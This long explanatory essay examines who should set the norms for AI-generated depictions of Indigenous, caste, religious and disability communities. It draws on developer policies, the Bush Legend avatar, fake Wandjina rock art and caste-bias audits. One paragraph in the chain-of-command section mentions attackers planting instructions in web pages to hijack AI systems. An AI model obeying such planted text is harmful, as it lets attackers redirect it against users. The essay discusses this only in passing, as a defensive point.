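# Whose norms should govern AI depictions of communities absent from policy writing

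## What is in dispute when an AI model depicts a people?

The dispute is over whose standards should govern how generative AI models depict a people, such as an Indigenous nation, a caste, a religious community or people who share a disability. These models make pictures and video from written requests, many of which concern such groups. The companies that build the models write the rules on what the models may show. Many of the groups depicted had no part in writing those rules, and some have their own standards about who may portray them, in what form and for what audience.

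A user might ask for a video of an Aboriginal elder in ceremonial body paint telling a sacred story. Aboriginal peoples are, with Torres Strait Islanders, the first peoples of Australia, and they belong to hundreds of language groups. The request involves at least four decisions.

Somebody has to decide whether to make the video at all. Refusing keeps strangers from using a ceremony as raw material. But it also leaves Aboriginal people out of a medium in which nearly everyone else can appear, and it may turn away an Aboriginal user who is entitled to tell the story.

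If the video goes ahead, the elder's skin needs markings, and no choice of markings is neutral. In *The problem with AI generated images*, an article for the Arts Law Centre of Australia, Okely explains that body markings are unique to each language group, carry sacred knowledge and follow strict guidelines on design and application. She describes AI-made stock pictures, sold under the label "Indigenous Australians", whose body markings are generic symbols with no link to any tradition. A model would either invent another such pattern or put a particular group's real design on a figure who belongs to no group.

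The story is also in dispute. Terri Janke, a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam lawyer, works on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP), the Australian term for Indigenous peoples' rights in their heritage, knowledge and cultural expressions. Janke (2026) writes in *Writing and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property in an AI World* that a story belongs to one Country, a term that takes in land, seas, waters, kin and people, and that moving it to another Country without cultural authority is a transgression. Some stories can be told only by certain people, and Janke warned in Te Ao Māori News' *How will AI affect Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander culture* (2024) that AI can mistake who has permission to tell or illustrate them. Nothing in the user's sentence shows whether the story is open or restricted. If the model makes up a story instead, the video presents it as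 a people's own when they never told it.

The remaining decision is whether to label the result. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes the visible and invisible marks of origin that OpenAI put on the output of Sora, its video tool, which it closed in April 2026. A viewer can learn from such a mark that a machine made the pictures, but not whether the body paint is nonsense or the real design of people who never agreed to its use.

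### From prompt to picture

Here, a norm is any standard, written or unwritten, for what a picture should or should not show. Knowing roughly how AI models work helps show where norms enter.

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written prompt, after training on an enormous number of captioned pictures. In one common design, diffusion, the developer adds random noise to the training pictures and trains a neural network to remove it, using the captions as a guide. The trained network can then start from pure noise and, guided by a new prompt, remove it step by step to produce a picture that resembles those with similar captions. Video models do much the same for a sequence of frames, and some add sound. Other systems build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, but they also depend on pairs of pictures and words. No step involves a rule about matters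 such as body paint, so the output for "Aboriginal elder" is roughly a blend of what people have published under such words.

Choosing training data already involves a choice about norms. OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5 on material from the public internet, commercial partners, and its users and trainers, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a document on the product's risks and safeguards. The company filtered that material to reduce personal information and explicit content, but filtering does not obtain consent from the people pictured. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus objected to this lack of consent in its statement *EMRIP19* (2026), stating that others already scrape and compile Indigenous faces, oral histories and cultural expressions without the peoples' knowledge or consent.

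Captions matter as much as pictures because they tie an image to a word. Okely reports that critics faulted Adobe Stock, the picture library with the meaningless markings, for captions that used offensive and outdated terms, some with racist connotations from Australia's colonial laws. A model trained on these images and captions would learn the invented markings together with the colonial vocabulary.

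After the main training, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. They often use people's ratings of which pictures are better, so the model learns to make pictures those raters prefer. Developers also use fine-tuning for safety, alongside lists of forbidden words and checks on finished images. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) reports that paraphrasing gets around the word lists, image checks miss some unsafe images, and fine-tuning often lowers picture quality.

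Several commercial systems rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image, usually without showing the user the new text. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, tested what the rewriting adds. They wrote 280 prompts for everyday scenes, such as a living room, and sent them to three systems from OpenAI and Google, first with no place named and then with a place and its language, in 31 combinations. To isolate the effect of the rewriting, they took original and rewritten prompts from one of the systems and gave both sets to the same two open image models, which have no rewriting step. For Australia, "outback" and "kangaroo" stood out in descriptions of the pictures only when the prompt had been rewritten.

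India was a partial exception, since the image models produced bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too. The main comparison also covered only four English-speaking countries, and the prompts concerned ordinary life, not ceremony. Even so, a rewriter could plausibly add red desert and white ochre to a request for an elder that mentioned neither.

The next stage is a series of checks. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model first screens the request against policy and refuses some requests. A second model then examines the text and any uploaded pictures. It also serves as an output filter, a separate program that scores the finished image and decides whether the user gets it. Video needs more checks, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes them for prompts, frames, audio transcripts and scene descriptions. In the elder's case, a rule about restricted stories would have to be applied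 to the transcript. But a filter needs something to compare the story with, and a community that keeps a story secret can hardly send the text to a software company.

All the checks apply categories from a written policy, which also defines success. OpenAI tested its safeguards with prompts designed to produce violations, and for one of the two 2.5 models, 1.09% of those prompts resulted in an image that violated OpenAI's policy and reached the user. An image of an elder with invented clan markings would count toward that figure only if the policy treated the markings as a violation.

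### Three ways to be absent

When people complain that a community is missing from AI policy, they may mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

The policy may omit the community or what the community cares about. OpenAI's test categories for Images 2.5 include sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, political content, and a catch-all covering religious figures and religious satire. They do not include ceremonial material that a people restricts. A slur against the elder falls under hate, but no category is specific to the misuse of his body paint.

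Or the community may have been absent when the policy was drafted. At a panel of the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in July 2026, Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway said that Indigenous peoples remain largely underrepresented in the processes that shape AI regulations, standards and ethical frameworks, according to a machine-generated UN transcript. Janke (2025) writes in *AI Got No Dreaming* that companies also often build AI systems without Indigenous participation or consent. This absence can be avoided. Wikimedia Australia, which supports Wikipedia and its sister projects in Australia, worked with Janke's law firm on a guide to ICIP and Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about their people, lands and cultures. Janke (2026) presents the guide in *Wikimedia and GLAMs* (galleries, libraries,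 archives and museums).

The people who test a model can also include no one from the community it depicts. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, notes that communities have had only a limited role in measuring image quality, although earlier research shows that ratings often differ between demographic groups. An outsider checking the elder video may approve it because the man looks dignified, the lighting is good and the hands have the right number of fingers, while someone from the relevant language group might notice a problem in the first frame.

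Fixing one absence may not fix the others. A company could name Indigenous peoples in its policy without speaking to any Indigenous people. It could also hire Aboriginal testers but give them a scoring sheet written by someone else. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* cites a view under which this would not count as participation, because the testers had no say over what to measure.

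### Communities, rules and consent

A depicted community is a group with a shared identity whose members, practices or sacred things appear in a model's output, whether or not any member uses the model. A company that listens only to its customers will miss people who are depicted but never use the model.

Two kinds of rule can conflict over how such a community is depicted. A general safety rule is set by a developer and covers every group alike, such as a ban on hateful content about protected groups. A community protocol is set by or with one community and governs what others may share about it, who may share it, with whom and on what terms. The elder video might satisfy every general rule and still break a protocol. Conversely, a community might welcome an image of its own ceremony that a cautious nudity filter would block. Writers and developers can use the ten principles of Janke's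 True Tracks framework, which include consent, secrecy, attribution and benefit sharing, to work out what to ask, but the answers have to come from the particular people concerned.

Many protocols rest on free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), which means agreement given without pressure, before the act and with full knowledge, and includes the freedom to refuse. In the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), "free" rules out coercion and manipulation, and requires that a people choose its own representatives and help design the consultation. "Prior" means involving the people before a project's crucial details are settled. "Informed" requires clear and accurate information in a language they understand, including the project's scope and whether it can be reversed. Agreement must cover each relevant aspect, and the parties must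 be able to review and renew it.

The Expert Mechanism also treats this consent as collective, so an individual member cannot give it for the people. If an elder agreed to have his portrait taken and it ended up in a training set, his agreement would not count as his nation's consent. The study was mainly about states, land and large projects such as mines, so applying it to image models needs an argument.

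No UN body has adopted an official definition of "Indigenous" to determine which peoples the norm covers. The United Nations' factsheet *Who are indigenous peoples?* instead offers a working understanding. It starts with self-identification and acceptance by the community, then adds historical continuity with societies that existed before colonisation or settlement, strong ties to a territory, distinct institutions, language and beliefs, a non-dominant position in society, and a resolve to continue as a distinct people. The UN prefers to identify Indigenous peoples rather than define them, and notes that some people choose not to disclose their origin. The factsheet does not provide a closed list that a developer could load into a filter.

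The dispute also involves groups that are not Indigenous. The Microsoft study involved three disability communities: blind people and people of short stature in Kenya, and little people in the United States. Its central idea is preferred representation, the way a community wishes to be portrayed, which goes beyond avoiding errors and insults. For example, a picture of a blind beggar could be accurate and inoffensive but still be what the blind community in Kenya least wants to see. That community wanted braille displays drawn correctly and pictures of blind students in education and careers, because many Kenyans think schooling is wasted on blind people.

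A picture can also mark a family as Dalit, from the groups at the bottom of the South Asian caste order, through occupation or dress that an outside reviewer would not notice. Religious communities sometimes object to depiction itself; many Muslims hold that no one should picture the Prophet Muhammad, however respectfully. Outsiders set the terms of these groups' portrayal, as they do for the elder's people. But the provisions on free, prior and informed consent in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples cover only Indigenous peoples, so an argument that works for one group may fail for another.

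### Four candidates for the decision

The developer has an obvious claim to decide. It built the system, it answers to courts and customers for what the system produces, and it can apply one rule to millions of requests. In the elder's case, a developer might reason that the video is not hateful, sexual or violent, and allow it.

The user asked for the picture and knows what it is for, which might be a school lesson, a film pitch or a joke. The freedom to imagine and portray others has a long history in art. The user may also belong to the community and have better standing than the company to say what is proper.

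The general public could decide through legislation, or through surveys and panels that show developers what most people accept. The public has a real interest because it sees the pictures and forms beliefs from them. The Microsoft researchers point out that visual media can change how others perceive a marginalised community and so affect its members' access to education and work. But a majority that knows little about body paint may be content with any video that looks respectful.

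The depicted community bears those effects, and it knows things the other three do not. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) argues that cultural representations have no definitive ground truth, so the community's knowledge and viewpoint are critical to determining what is appropriate. It also acknowledges that members may disagree about which parts of their culture deserve attention. An elder's nation might refuse the video, allow it with a storyteller of its choosing, or remain divided over it.

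The same candidate's norms need not govern all four decisions about the elder. Viewers everywhere have an interest in knowing that AI made the video, so the public has a plausible claim to a say over the label, even if it has none over which markings go on the skin.

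## What do developers' rules say about depicting communities?

The published rules of OpenAI and Microsoft mostly concern contempt. Both forbid content that attacks people for protected traits such as race. Neither company's rule against hate clearly covers a picture that shows no contempt for a community but invents its ceremonies, or one that copies a real ceremony without permission.

The most detailed text is the Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how the models behind its products should behave. The version cited here dates from 27 October 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The revision of 18 December 2025 added principles for users under 18. The revision of 18 August 2026 dealt mainly with teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises, and how models should describe their own limits. OpenAI's summaries of these revisions also mention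 small edits, but no change in how models should treat cultures or groups.

Besides the Model Spec, OpenAI has usage policies and safety categories for its image tools. The spec also matters for pictures, because ChatGPT users ask a language model for them and because some of its rules, such as the one on erotica and gore, expressly cover visual content.

Microsoft has a conduct policy on what users may create and share, and a separate code that binds businesses building on its AI services. It merged several older codes into the business code and changed the wording to fit new regulation such as the EU's AI Act.

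A third text, for the models Microsoft builds itself, is still a draft. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it runs to 37 pages, aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence, and should guide model development from 2027. Microsoft opened the draft to public consultation in September 2026 with a notice, *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026), so a community that wanted a rule about depicting ceremonies could ask for one. The company's models include an image generator, MAI-Image-2.6. Human control in Revell's sense concerns whether people can direct an AI system at all, and doesn't settle which people should decide what an image generator shows.

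### How a protected-group rule works

OpenAI's rule is that the assistant "must not generate hateful content targeting protected groups". OpenAI defines these groups by race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, "etc." Hateful content includes slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises. No user or business can switch the rule off.

The list includes religious communities and disabled people but not caste or Indigenous identity. Because it ends in "etc.", a model would probably still treat an attack on Dalits or Aboriginal people as an attack on a protected group, but it would have to infer that.

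To apply the rule, a reviewer or a model needs to find hostility towards people singled out by a shared trait. In OpenAI's examples, the assistant should refuse to write taunts aimed at a gay schoolboy or list reasons for putting Christians in camps. It should help with an advertisement for a roommate but leave out "no white people". It may write "no parents", since parents are not a protected group. The assistant may also reproduce hateful material for criticism or teaching, so long as it does not endorse it.

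The rule protects people but leaves their practices open to argument, as one of OpenAI's examples shows. A user asks for a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy, the attempt to change the sexuality or gender identity of gay and trans people, is outdated and harmful. OpenAI wants the assistant to write it, and the model answer includes the point that criticizing a practice does not condemn any religion or group. This distinction is easy to defend when a practice hurts someone, because a rule that shielded every practice from unwelcome treatment would shield that one too. But it also means the rule doesn't cover a ceremony unless someone uses the ceremony to insult the people who hold it.

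Microsoft defines hateful conduct somewhat more broadly, including the promotion of harmful stereotypes about people because of a protected trait. A reviewer could apply this rule to a model that showed every Aboriginal person in a red desert with a spear, but would have to decide that the stereotype was harmful and that the user was promoting it.

Microsoft's list also covers images "widely recognized as communicating hatred or racial superiority". Such a ban is workable because moderators anywhere can learn the same set of widely recognised symbols. They can still make mistakes, because the swastika is a Nazi emblem to most Europeans but a sacred sign to Hindus, Buddhists and Jains. They also would not recognise a restricted clan design or a secret story.

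### What passes the rule

Suppose a user asks for a picture of an elder leading a ritual that no people has ever performed, and the result is flattering, with a polite caption. OpenAI's rule on hate would not apply. Microsoft's clause on stereotypes might apply if the ritual repeated an old insult, but a flattering invention is harder to call harmful, even if viewers believe it.

The rules also allow depictions of fictional members of a real people. A company could put an imaginary Sámi reindeer herder in an advertisement without asking any Sámi person. OpenAI has a strict privacy rule, but it covers private or sensitive information about particular people, such as their phone numbers and home addresses, so it doesn't apply to an imaginary herder. The Sámi might well feel that the advertisement trades on their identity, but the rule gives them no grounds to object.

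The restricted design is the most awkward case because accuracy makes the problem worse, and a more capable model, trained on more photographs, is more likely to get the design right. OpenAI has a category called "restricted content", but it covers things like sensitive personal data and instructions for making weapons. Another of its rules requires the assistant to respect creators and their intellectual property. The examples are a song's lyrics and a paywalled news article, both of which have an identifiable owner. They don't settle whether a design that a clan has held for generations has a "creator" in the same sense.

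The rules also don't cover depictions of the dead. Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities restrict showing images of people who have died, and an image model can produce a new picture of such a person from old ones. If the portrait were dignified, it would not break the rules on hate, gore or abuse.

These gaps matter more because OpenAI describes the chapter containing its refusal rules as "a currently comprehensive snapshot" of the situations in which the assistant should hold back, rather than as a set of examples. No rule in that chapter mentions sacred material, culturally restricted knowledge or images of the dead. The chapter is mostly about dangers such as weapons, child abuse, extremism and self-harm, and its omission of subjects such as clan designs is not a sign of hostility toward clans.

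### Respect for "less mainstream" traditions

OpenAI's closest thing to a rule on cultural depiction is one sentence in a part of the Model Spec about objectivity. When the assistant presents "less mainstream cultural, religious, or political traditions or institutions", it should supply proper cultural context and represent the group with respect.

The accompanying example is about the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains what a jirga does and why people value it, and adds that some of its rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. A bad answer calls it tribal and recommends modern courts. OpenAI marks this answer as judgmental and lacking in cultural respect.

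This rule goes further than the rule on hate, since the example of a bad answer contains no slur. It would plausibly improve what ChatGPT tells a user who asks about an Aboriginal ceremony, but it is much weaker for pictures. Under the same part of the spec, the assistant should go along with creative requests without imposing an objective point of view, and most requests for an invented scene are creative. Users can also override the rule, because it is only a default. And respect in the example is a matter of tone, so a writer in California could produce the approved answer about the jirga without consulting anyone who has attended one.

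The meaning of "mainstream" also depends on the writer's perspective. A jirga is mainstream in a district where people take their disputes to it.

### Who can give the model instructions

OpenAI ranks instructions in what it calls a chain of command. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come OpenAI's other instructions, then those of businesses that build apps on its models (which OpenAI calls "developers"), then those of users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. Subject to the root rules, all remaining power goes to OpenAI, these businesses and users.

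The people in the picture have no place in this ranking. They can influence an image only by persuading someone who does.

Under OpenAI's rules, a protocol that a community publishes online has no authority over the assistant by default. Suppose the assistant searches the web for reference material and finds a page on which an Aboriginal art centre asks outsiders not to reproduce its designs. The assistant should treat that request as information, as it should any instructions in web pages, attached files or quoted text. Since October 2025, OpenAI has allowed such material implicit authority in cases where following it fits what the user wants, but a protocol that restrains the user will seldom meet that condition.

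This rule is sensible because attackers plant instructions in web pages to hijack AI systems, and a model that obeyed any page claiming to speak for a community would be easy to fool. An exception for community protocols would therefore need some way to tell genuine ones from fakes. A user can also upload a photograph of real body paint and ask for changes. OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users have the rights and permissions to provide the material they ask it to transform. This is convenient for someone editing a holiday photo, but under a community protocol, the first step is to ask who gave permission.

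A community organisation can get a place in the ranking by building its own app and writing its protocol into the app's instructions, which would outrank anything a user typed. OpenAI gives app builders wide latitude, reasoning that those who impose overly restrictive rules will lose customers in an open market. That reasoning fits poorly with a protocol meant to restrict, though an organisation serving its own members may not care about losing customers. The protocol would apply only within the app, and anyone who disliked it could use ChatGPT instead.

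Even inside the app, some protocols might conflict with another root rule. Under that rule, the assistant should not discriminate by protected traits when it helps people make decisions, unless law or context requires it. OpenAI's example of an exception is an age limit. Some stories are open only to men, only to women, or only to people of a certain descent. "Context" might be read broadly enough to cover these restrictions, but OpenAI gives no similar example.

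OpenAI wants its models to comply with the law where they operate, within limits set by its commitments on safety and human rights. Apart from legal requirements, local adaptation of its own consumer products can override only guidelines. An Australian version of ChatGPT therefore couldn't set aside a higher-ranking rule merely because Aboriginal communities asked, but a statute might require it to. The assistant would then have to tell the user what type of material it had left out and why, without revealing the material. That seems tolerable for secret knowledge, provided that outsiders are allowed to know it exists.

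### Why the companies prefer general rules

OpenAI explains its choices at some length, and several of its reasons are good ones.

OpenAI wants users to know what to expect. It writes that a model could in theory derive many answers from broad principles, but that doing so on the fly is too hard in practice and makes behaviour less predictable. This concern applies to depictions, since a model that guessed at each language group's protocol would refuse one picture and allow a nearly identical one. But it is a concern about improvised rules, and applies much less to a written protocol that a community has supplied and a company has agreed to follow.

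OpenAI also aims to maximise users' autonomy and avoid being paternalistic, and it tells the assistant to refuse only when the chain of command requires it. When OpenAI announced an earlier revision of its guidelines, it stressed that users and developers can override most of them to adapt the model to their needs within fixed boundaries. Because its products have hundreds of millions of users, it worries that a model that avoids a topic "may shut out some viewpoints from public life". Novelists and film-makers have obvious reasons to agree, and so might a member of a small community whose relatives disapprove of the story she wants to tell.

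Equal treatment is another reason for general rules. OpenAI asks for the same reasoning and standards in similar situations, and a rule about hate applies in the same way to Christians, Dalits and blind people. A company that followed one people's protocol would have to explain why it ignored another's. But the situations may not be similar. If one people restricts a design and another sells its designs on tea towels, giving the same permissive answer for both ignores a relevant difference.

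OpenAI is also reluctant to pass judgment on cultures. It writes that the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", and concedes that this may leave the assistant neutral on matters that some people find offensive. This modesty is probably wise for a software company, since few Aboriginal people would want OpenAI to decide which of their stories are sacred. Neutrality works well enough when the assistant describes a dispute and leaves the reader to choose. But when a user asks for a disputed image, declining to judge means producing it, which favours the user.

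OpenAI's rules also partly serve its own interests. The Model Spec openly lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims. OpenAI imposes root rules only where it thinks they are necessary for the "broad spectrum of developers and users" of its models. A people of a few thousand, with few subscribers and no clear legal claim, carries little weight under these criteria.

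OpenAI says it wants outside help. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) favours AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", and when OpenAI introduced the first version of the Model Spec in 2024, it asked how best to engage the general public. The September 2025 revision used public input from a process called Collective Alignment, according to its release notes. The entry does not name any community consulted about its own depiction.

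### The elder request under these rules

Under the Model Spec, an assistant asked to depict an Aboriginal elder in ceremonial paint has no clear grounds to refuse, and OpenAI tells it to assume good intentions. If the user asked it to show the elder as drunk and ridiculous as a joke about his race, the rule on hate would forbid it. Microsoft's conduct policy would probably lead to the same result in both cases.

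The rules on hate prohibit neither an invented pattern nor a real one, so the model has to decide which markings to use. A model trying to follow the sentence about respect might ask the user which language group he meant. Under OpenAI's text, the model may ask this but doesn't have to, and it should avoid unnecessary questions.

The story is the only case where a firm prohibition might apply. If the user asks for a sacred story word for word from a published collection, the rule on creators' rights could stop the assistant from reciting it. But the copyright may belong to the anthropologist who wrote the story down. The assistant could then retell the story in its own words, and the people it came from would have no rule to invoke.

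## What goes wrong in AI depictions of these communities?

Communities complain about AI depictions for roughly five reasons. Someone may invent a member of the community and present that person as real. A model may blend distinct peoples into one generic image, which critics call flattening. A generated picture may pass for a people's historical heritage, or it may imitate art that is sacred or belongs to particular clans. A picture may also repeat a degrading stereotype, the only one of these faults that comes close to what the companies' rules on hate forbid.

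### An invented Aboriginal presenter

In December 2025 an AI-generated, Aboriginal-looking man called Jarren began to appear in short wildlife videos under the name Bush Legend. He stood on red dirt near snakes and crocodiles, said "mate" and "crikey", and sometimes wore ochre body paint while a yidaki (didgeridoo) played in the background. His creator is Keagan Mason, a content creator in New Zealand. Australian reports describe Mason as South African. When the New Zealand Herald asked about this, he said he was a New Zealander and had lived in New Zealand for over 30 years, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind 'digital blackface' controversy revealed as living in NZ*.

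NITV's *No Mob, No Country* reported that by January 2026 the pages had about 92,000 followers on Facebook, 89,000 on Instagram and 25,000 on TikTok. Many followers thought Jarren was a real person, and one viewer called him "a natural".

Sources disagree about how openly Mason labelled the videos. He says he always labelled them clearly. NITV quotes page descriptions that mention AI-generated visuals, and another that calls the pages "digitally created for education & awareness". But Guenzler (2026), in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'*, found no AI label on the Facebook and Instagram videos, although Meta says it may require one for photorealistic video. He also confirmed that the pages used filters to delete comments that called the videos AI-generated. Tamika Worrell, a senior lecturer in critical Indigenous studies at Macquarie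 University, writes in Live Science's *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated* that the profiles disclosed the use of AI and some videos carried a watermark or caption, but that many viewers would still not know. These accounts are compatible if most of the disclosure was in the profiles, though the deleted comments are harder to reconcile with openness.

Mason says the project is about wildlife and does not claim to be Indigenous storytelling. In one video, he had Jarren tell critics to scroll on if they didn't like it. Worrell asks why animal stories need the likeness of an Aboriginal man at all. Her question is fair, because the facts about redback spiders would be the same from any presenter. She sees the persona and the yidaki music as an attempt to create cultural authority. The series also has problems as education. One video showed a thylacine skeleton with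 bones in the ear flaps, and Damian Duffy, a non-Indigenous nature guide, told NITV that the series might encourage people to approach dangerous animals.

Worrell calls the practice "AI Blakface", after blackface, in which white performers painted their faces to play Black characters. She objects that Mason, who made Jarren, answers to no Aboriginal community, and she argues that any money from such a character should go to the communities whose likeness it uses. Mason charged subscribers a few dollars a month. Worrell also read comments that praised the fictional Jarren while denigrating all other Indigenous people.

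Mason had earlier used AI-generated Māori avatars to present made-up news. Peter-Lucas Jones, the head of the Māori media company Te Hiku Media, told the Herald that non-Indigenous people who make Indigenous content must engage with Indigenous people. In his view, even if they have good intentions, "it's not their story to tell".

A clear label on every video would deal with the deception, but it would not address Worrell and Jones's objections about who made Jarren and whether the maker is accountable to anyone. Someone who thinks novelists may invent characters from other peoples could reasonably find a labelled Jarren acceptable. OECD's *AI-Generated Indigenous Avatar Sparks Outcry Over Cultural Appropriation*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the case as a violation of rights and a harm to communities. That classification carries little weight, because AI wrote the assessment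 and the OECD says it does not represent its official views.

### Flattening

The stock pictures with meaningless body markings that Okely criticised became a public controversy in March 2025. Guenzler (2025), in *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks*, described many AI images labelled "Indigenous Australians" on Adobe Stock. Besides the markings, some of the children looked South-East Asian, and one man wore a headband with a Native American-inspired design. This is one of the better-documented cases because readers who know the cultures can check the errors in the screenshots.

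Adobe replied that it was continually auditing its collections and exploring how to update its Reconciliation Action Plan, a set of public commitments towards Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. It said that pictures not marked "editorial only" reflected the contributor's creative vision and that nobody should interpret them as factual. This reasonably describes stock photography in general, but a designer who searches for "Indigenous Australians" and puts the result in a school brochure passes on the picture without the disclaimer.

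*How AI is creating a new form of tech colonialism*, by Murdoch University media scholars Stasiuk and McMullan, traces the flattening of Indigenous cultures to the training data. Pictures of Indigenous art, clothing and artefacts may not be labelled with the language group, so a model may learn a single category for Australia, which has more than 250 Indigenous languages. Stasiuk and McMullan saw an image generator put a traditional Papuan headdress on an elderly First Nations man. Early versions of Midjourney responded to the prompt "Indigenous Australians" with images of what appeared to be African tribespeople.

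Newer models probably make fewer mistakes as crude as that, but they still can't tell which people a user means by "an Indigenous Australian".

### False heritage

In August 2025, several history-themed Facebook pages shared a picture of a tall, thin figure painted on a cliff in the Kimberley, a region of Western Australia. The caption said Indigenous Australians had painted it thousands of years ago in the Wandjina tradition. Wandjina are creation spirits associated with rain and sacred to several Kimberley peoples, including the Worrorra and Ngarinyin.

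*AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'* (Dirga, 2025) reports that Kirsty Burgu, a Ngarinyin Worrorra artist, judged a picture of a Wandjina on an exposed cliff to be fake. The figure had six fingers and lacked the halo that represents cumulus clouds. Sven Ouzman, an archaeologist and rock art expert, added that real Wandjina usually appear inside rock shelters, often on a white painted background, and have large eyes and no mouth. Paint on an exposed cliff would also be very unlikely to last for thousands of years. One of the people standing below the figure had an implausibly long arm, a common sign of AI. AFP's *Experts rubbish Aboriginal 'Wandjina art' image that bears AI signs* (2025) had reported similar objections about a week earlier.

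Experts could settle whether the painting was real, but the picture still appeared in other false stories. Facebook, TikTok and YouTube users posted it, sometimes in mirror image, as an ancient discovery in India. In Pursuit's *AI is distorting archaeology and flattening Indigenous Knowledge* (2026), University of Melbourne researchers warn more generally that AI can spread false histories and strip Indigenous knowledge of context, consent and community control.

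The custodians object to more than the false date and place. Ouzman explained that they regard a Wandjina as an ancestral being on or in the rock, not an "image", and that misrepresenting it "does violence to the being". Burgu gave direct evidence of offence when she called the misuse of a sacred being disrespectful and upsetting, and Ouzman also reported distress among Worrorra people. If the generator had drawn the halo and fingers correctly, the fact-checkers would have had less evidence to work with, but the custodians might have been just as upset.

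### Imitation of sacred and clan-owned art

Many coastal Indigenous cultures in Canada and the United States draw in a style called formline, in which a single line, the formline, connects everything in the design. Dozens of free AI generators can now produce such designs quickly. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models* (2026) records the objections of two sisters who draw formline designs by hand. The Nuu-chah-nulth are a group of First Nations on the west coast of Vancouver Island.

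Koyah Morgan-Banke, who is 20, calls the generated designs "formline vomit". She thinks few people know how much effort and culture go into real ones. She learned the method from her sister Bayja, 24, who draws largely to tell stories and also turns to drawing in hard times. Neither sister points to a particular design that a generator copied. That would make a copyright claim difficult, because copyright law generally protects works and not styles, but their objection doesn't depend on copying.

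The sisters stress somewhat different remedies. Koyah wants artists to be paid when AI replicates their work. Payment would help if the wrong is theft, but not with her other objection, that art is supposed to be something only a human can make. She doesn't reject AI in general; she studies neuroscience and welcomes it for data analysis. Bayja thinks it should be illegal to hide that AI made something, and the Indigenous marketing company she works for never sends AI work to clients, even as a draft.

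Governments can misuse a people's symbols too. In *Indigenous Peoples and AI*, an article for the Indigenous rights organisation Cultural Survival, Kasosi (2025) writes that Kenya's State Department of Culture used AI-generated images of Maasai culture in a public campaign in 2024. Kasosi, who is Maasai, objects most to images of men wearing a neck ornament that belongs to women and signifies their role, status and spiritual connection within the community. An outsider could easily miss this mistake, especially as the article also pictures a neck choker that both sexes wear, but the department could presumably have asked a Maasai person to check the images first. Kasosi regards the mistake as a cultural transgression and argues that states and developers violate Indigenous rights when they reproduce sacred imagery without oversight or consent. The account comes from one writer and does not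 include the department's side.

Restrictions on images of the dead raise a related problem. Corey Tutt, a Kamilaroi man who founded the science education charity DeadlyScience, told NITV that AI images resembling deceased people troubled him even more than AI that replicates cultural knowledge. NITV's report does not describe any specific image, so his remark is evidence of the concern but not of how often such images appear.

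### Degrading stereotypes

Caste provides the clearest examples. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues showed a Dalit academic from India what image models produced for "Daily life of a Dalit person". She saw dirt, hardship and poverty, but no Dalit dances or celebrations. When the prompt asked for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, the models showed an upper-caste celebration. She objected to poverty being the only marker of Dalit life, but did not ask for pictures that hid it.

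*OpenAI è molto popolare in India* (Christopher, 2025), an MIT Technology Review investigation that covered ChatGPT and Sora, reported that caste bias pervades OpenAI's models. India is OpenAI's second-largest market, so the company can hardly treat caste as a marginal concern.

Text models associate caste with occupation and intelligence. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to complete "The sewage cleaner is", it often answered "Dalit". When they asked who is clever, it overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin", the highest-ranking caste. The article also describes an audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude in which one prompt asked for the name of a person doing manual scavenging, the removal of human waste by hand, which India outlawed decades ago. All three models supplied a name without objecting.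 Grok chose Ramesh Valmiki, whose surname has historical ties to communities forced into that work.

The same audit found that models can also err by avoiding caste. When asked to polish an email from "a Dalit researcher", Gemini removed the word "Dalit", which many people choose as a political identity. Claude kept the word in one case and deleted it in another. Grok, which had made the crudest link between caste and scavenging, was the most likely to keep it. Training a model simply to leave caste out would therefore prevent some insults but also erase some people's descriptions of themselves.

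The article gives examples but no overall rates, and the audit tested only text. Its findings may still apply to images, because a prompt rewriter with these associations could add details such as sewage to a request that didn't include them.

### What community members see

News reports cover the errors that somebody noticed. To learn how common such errors are, researchers have to show community members a set of pictures chosen without regard to whether they are offensive.

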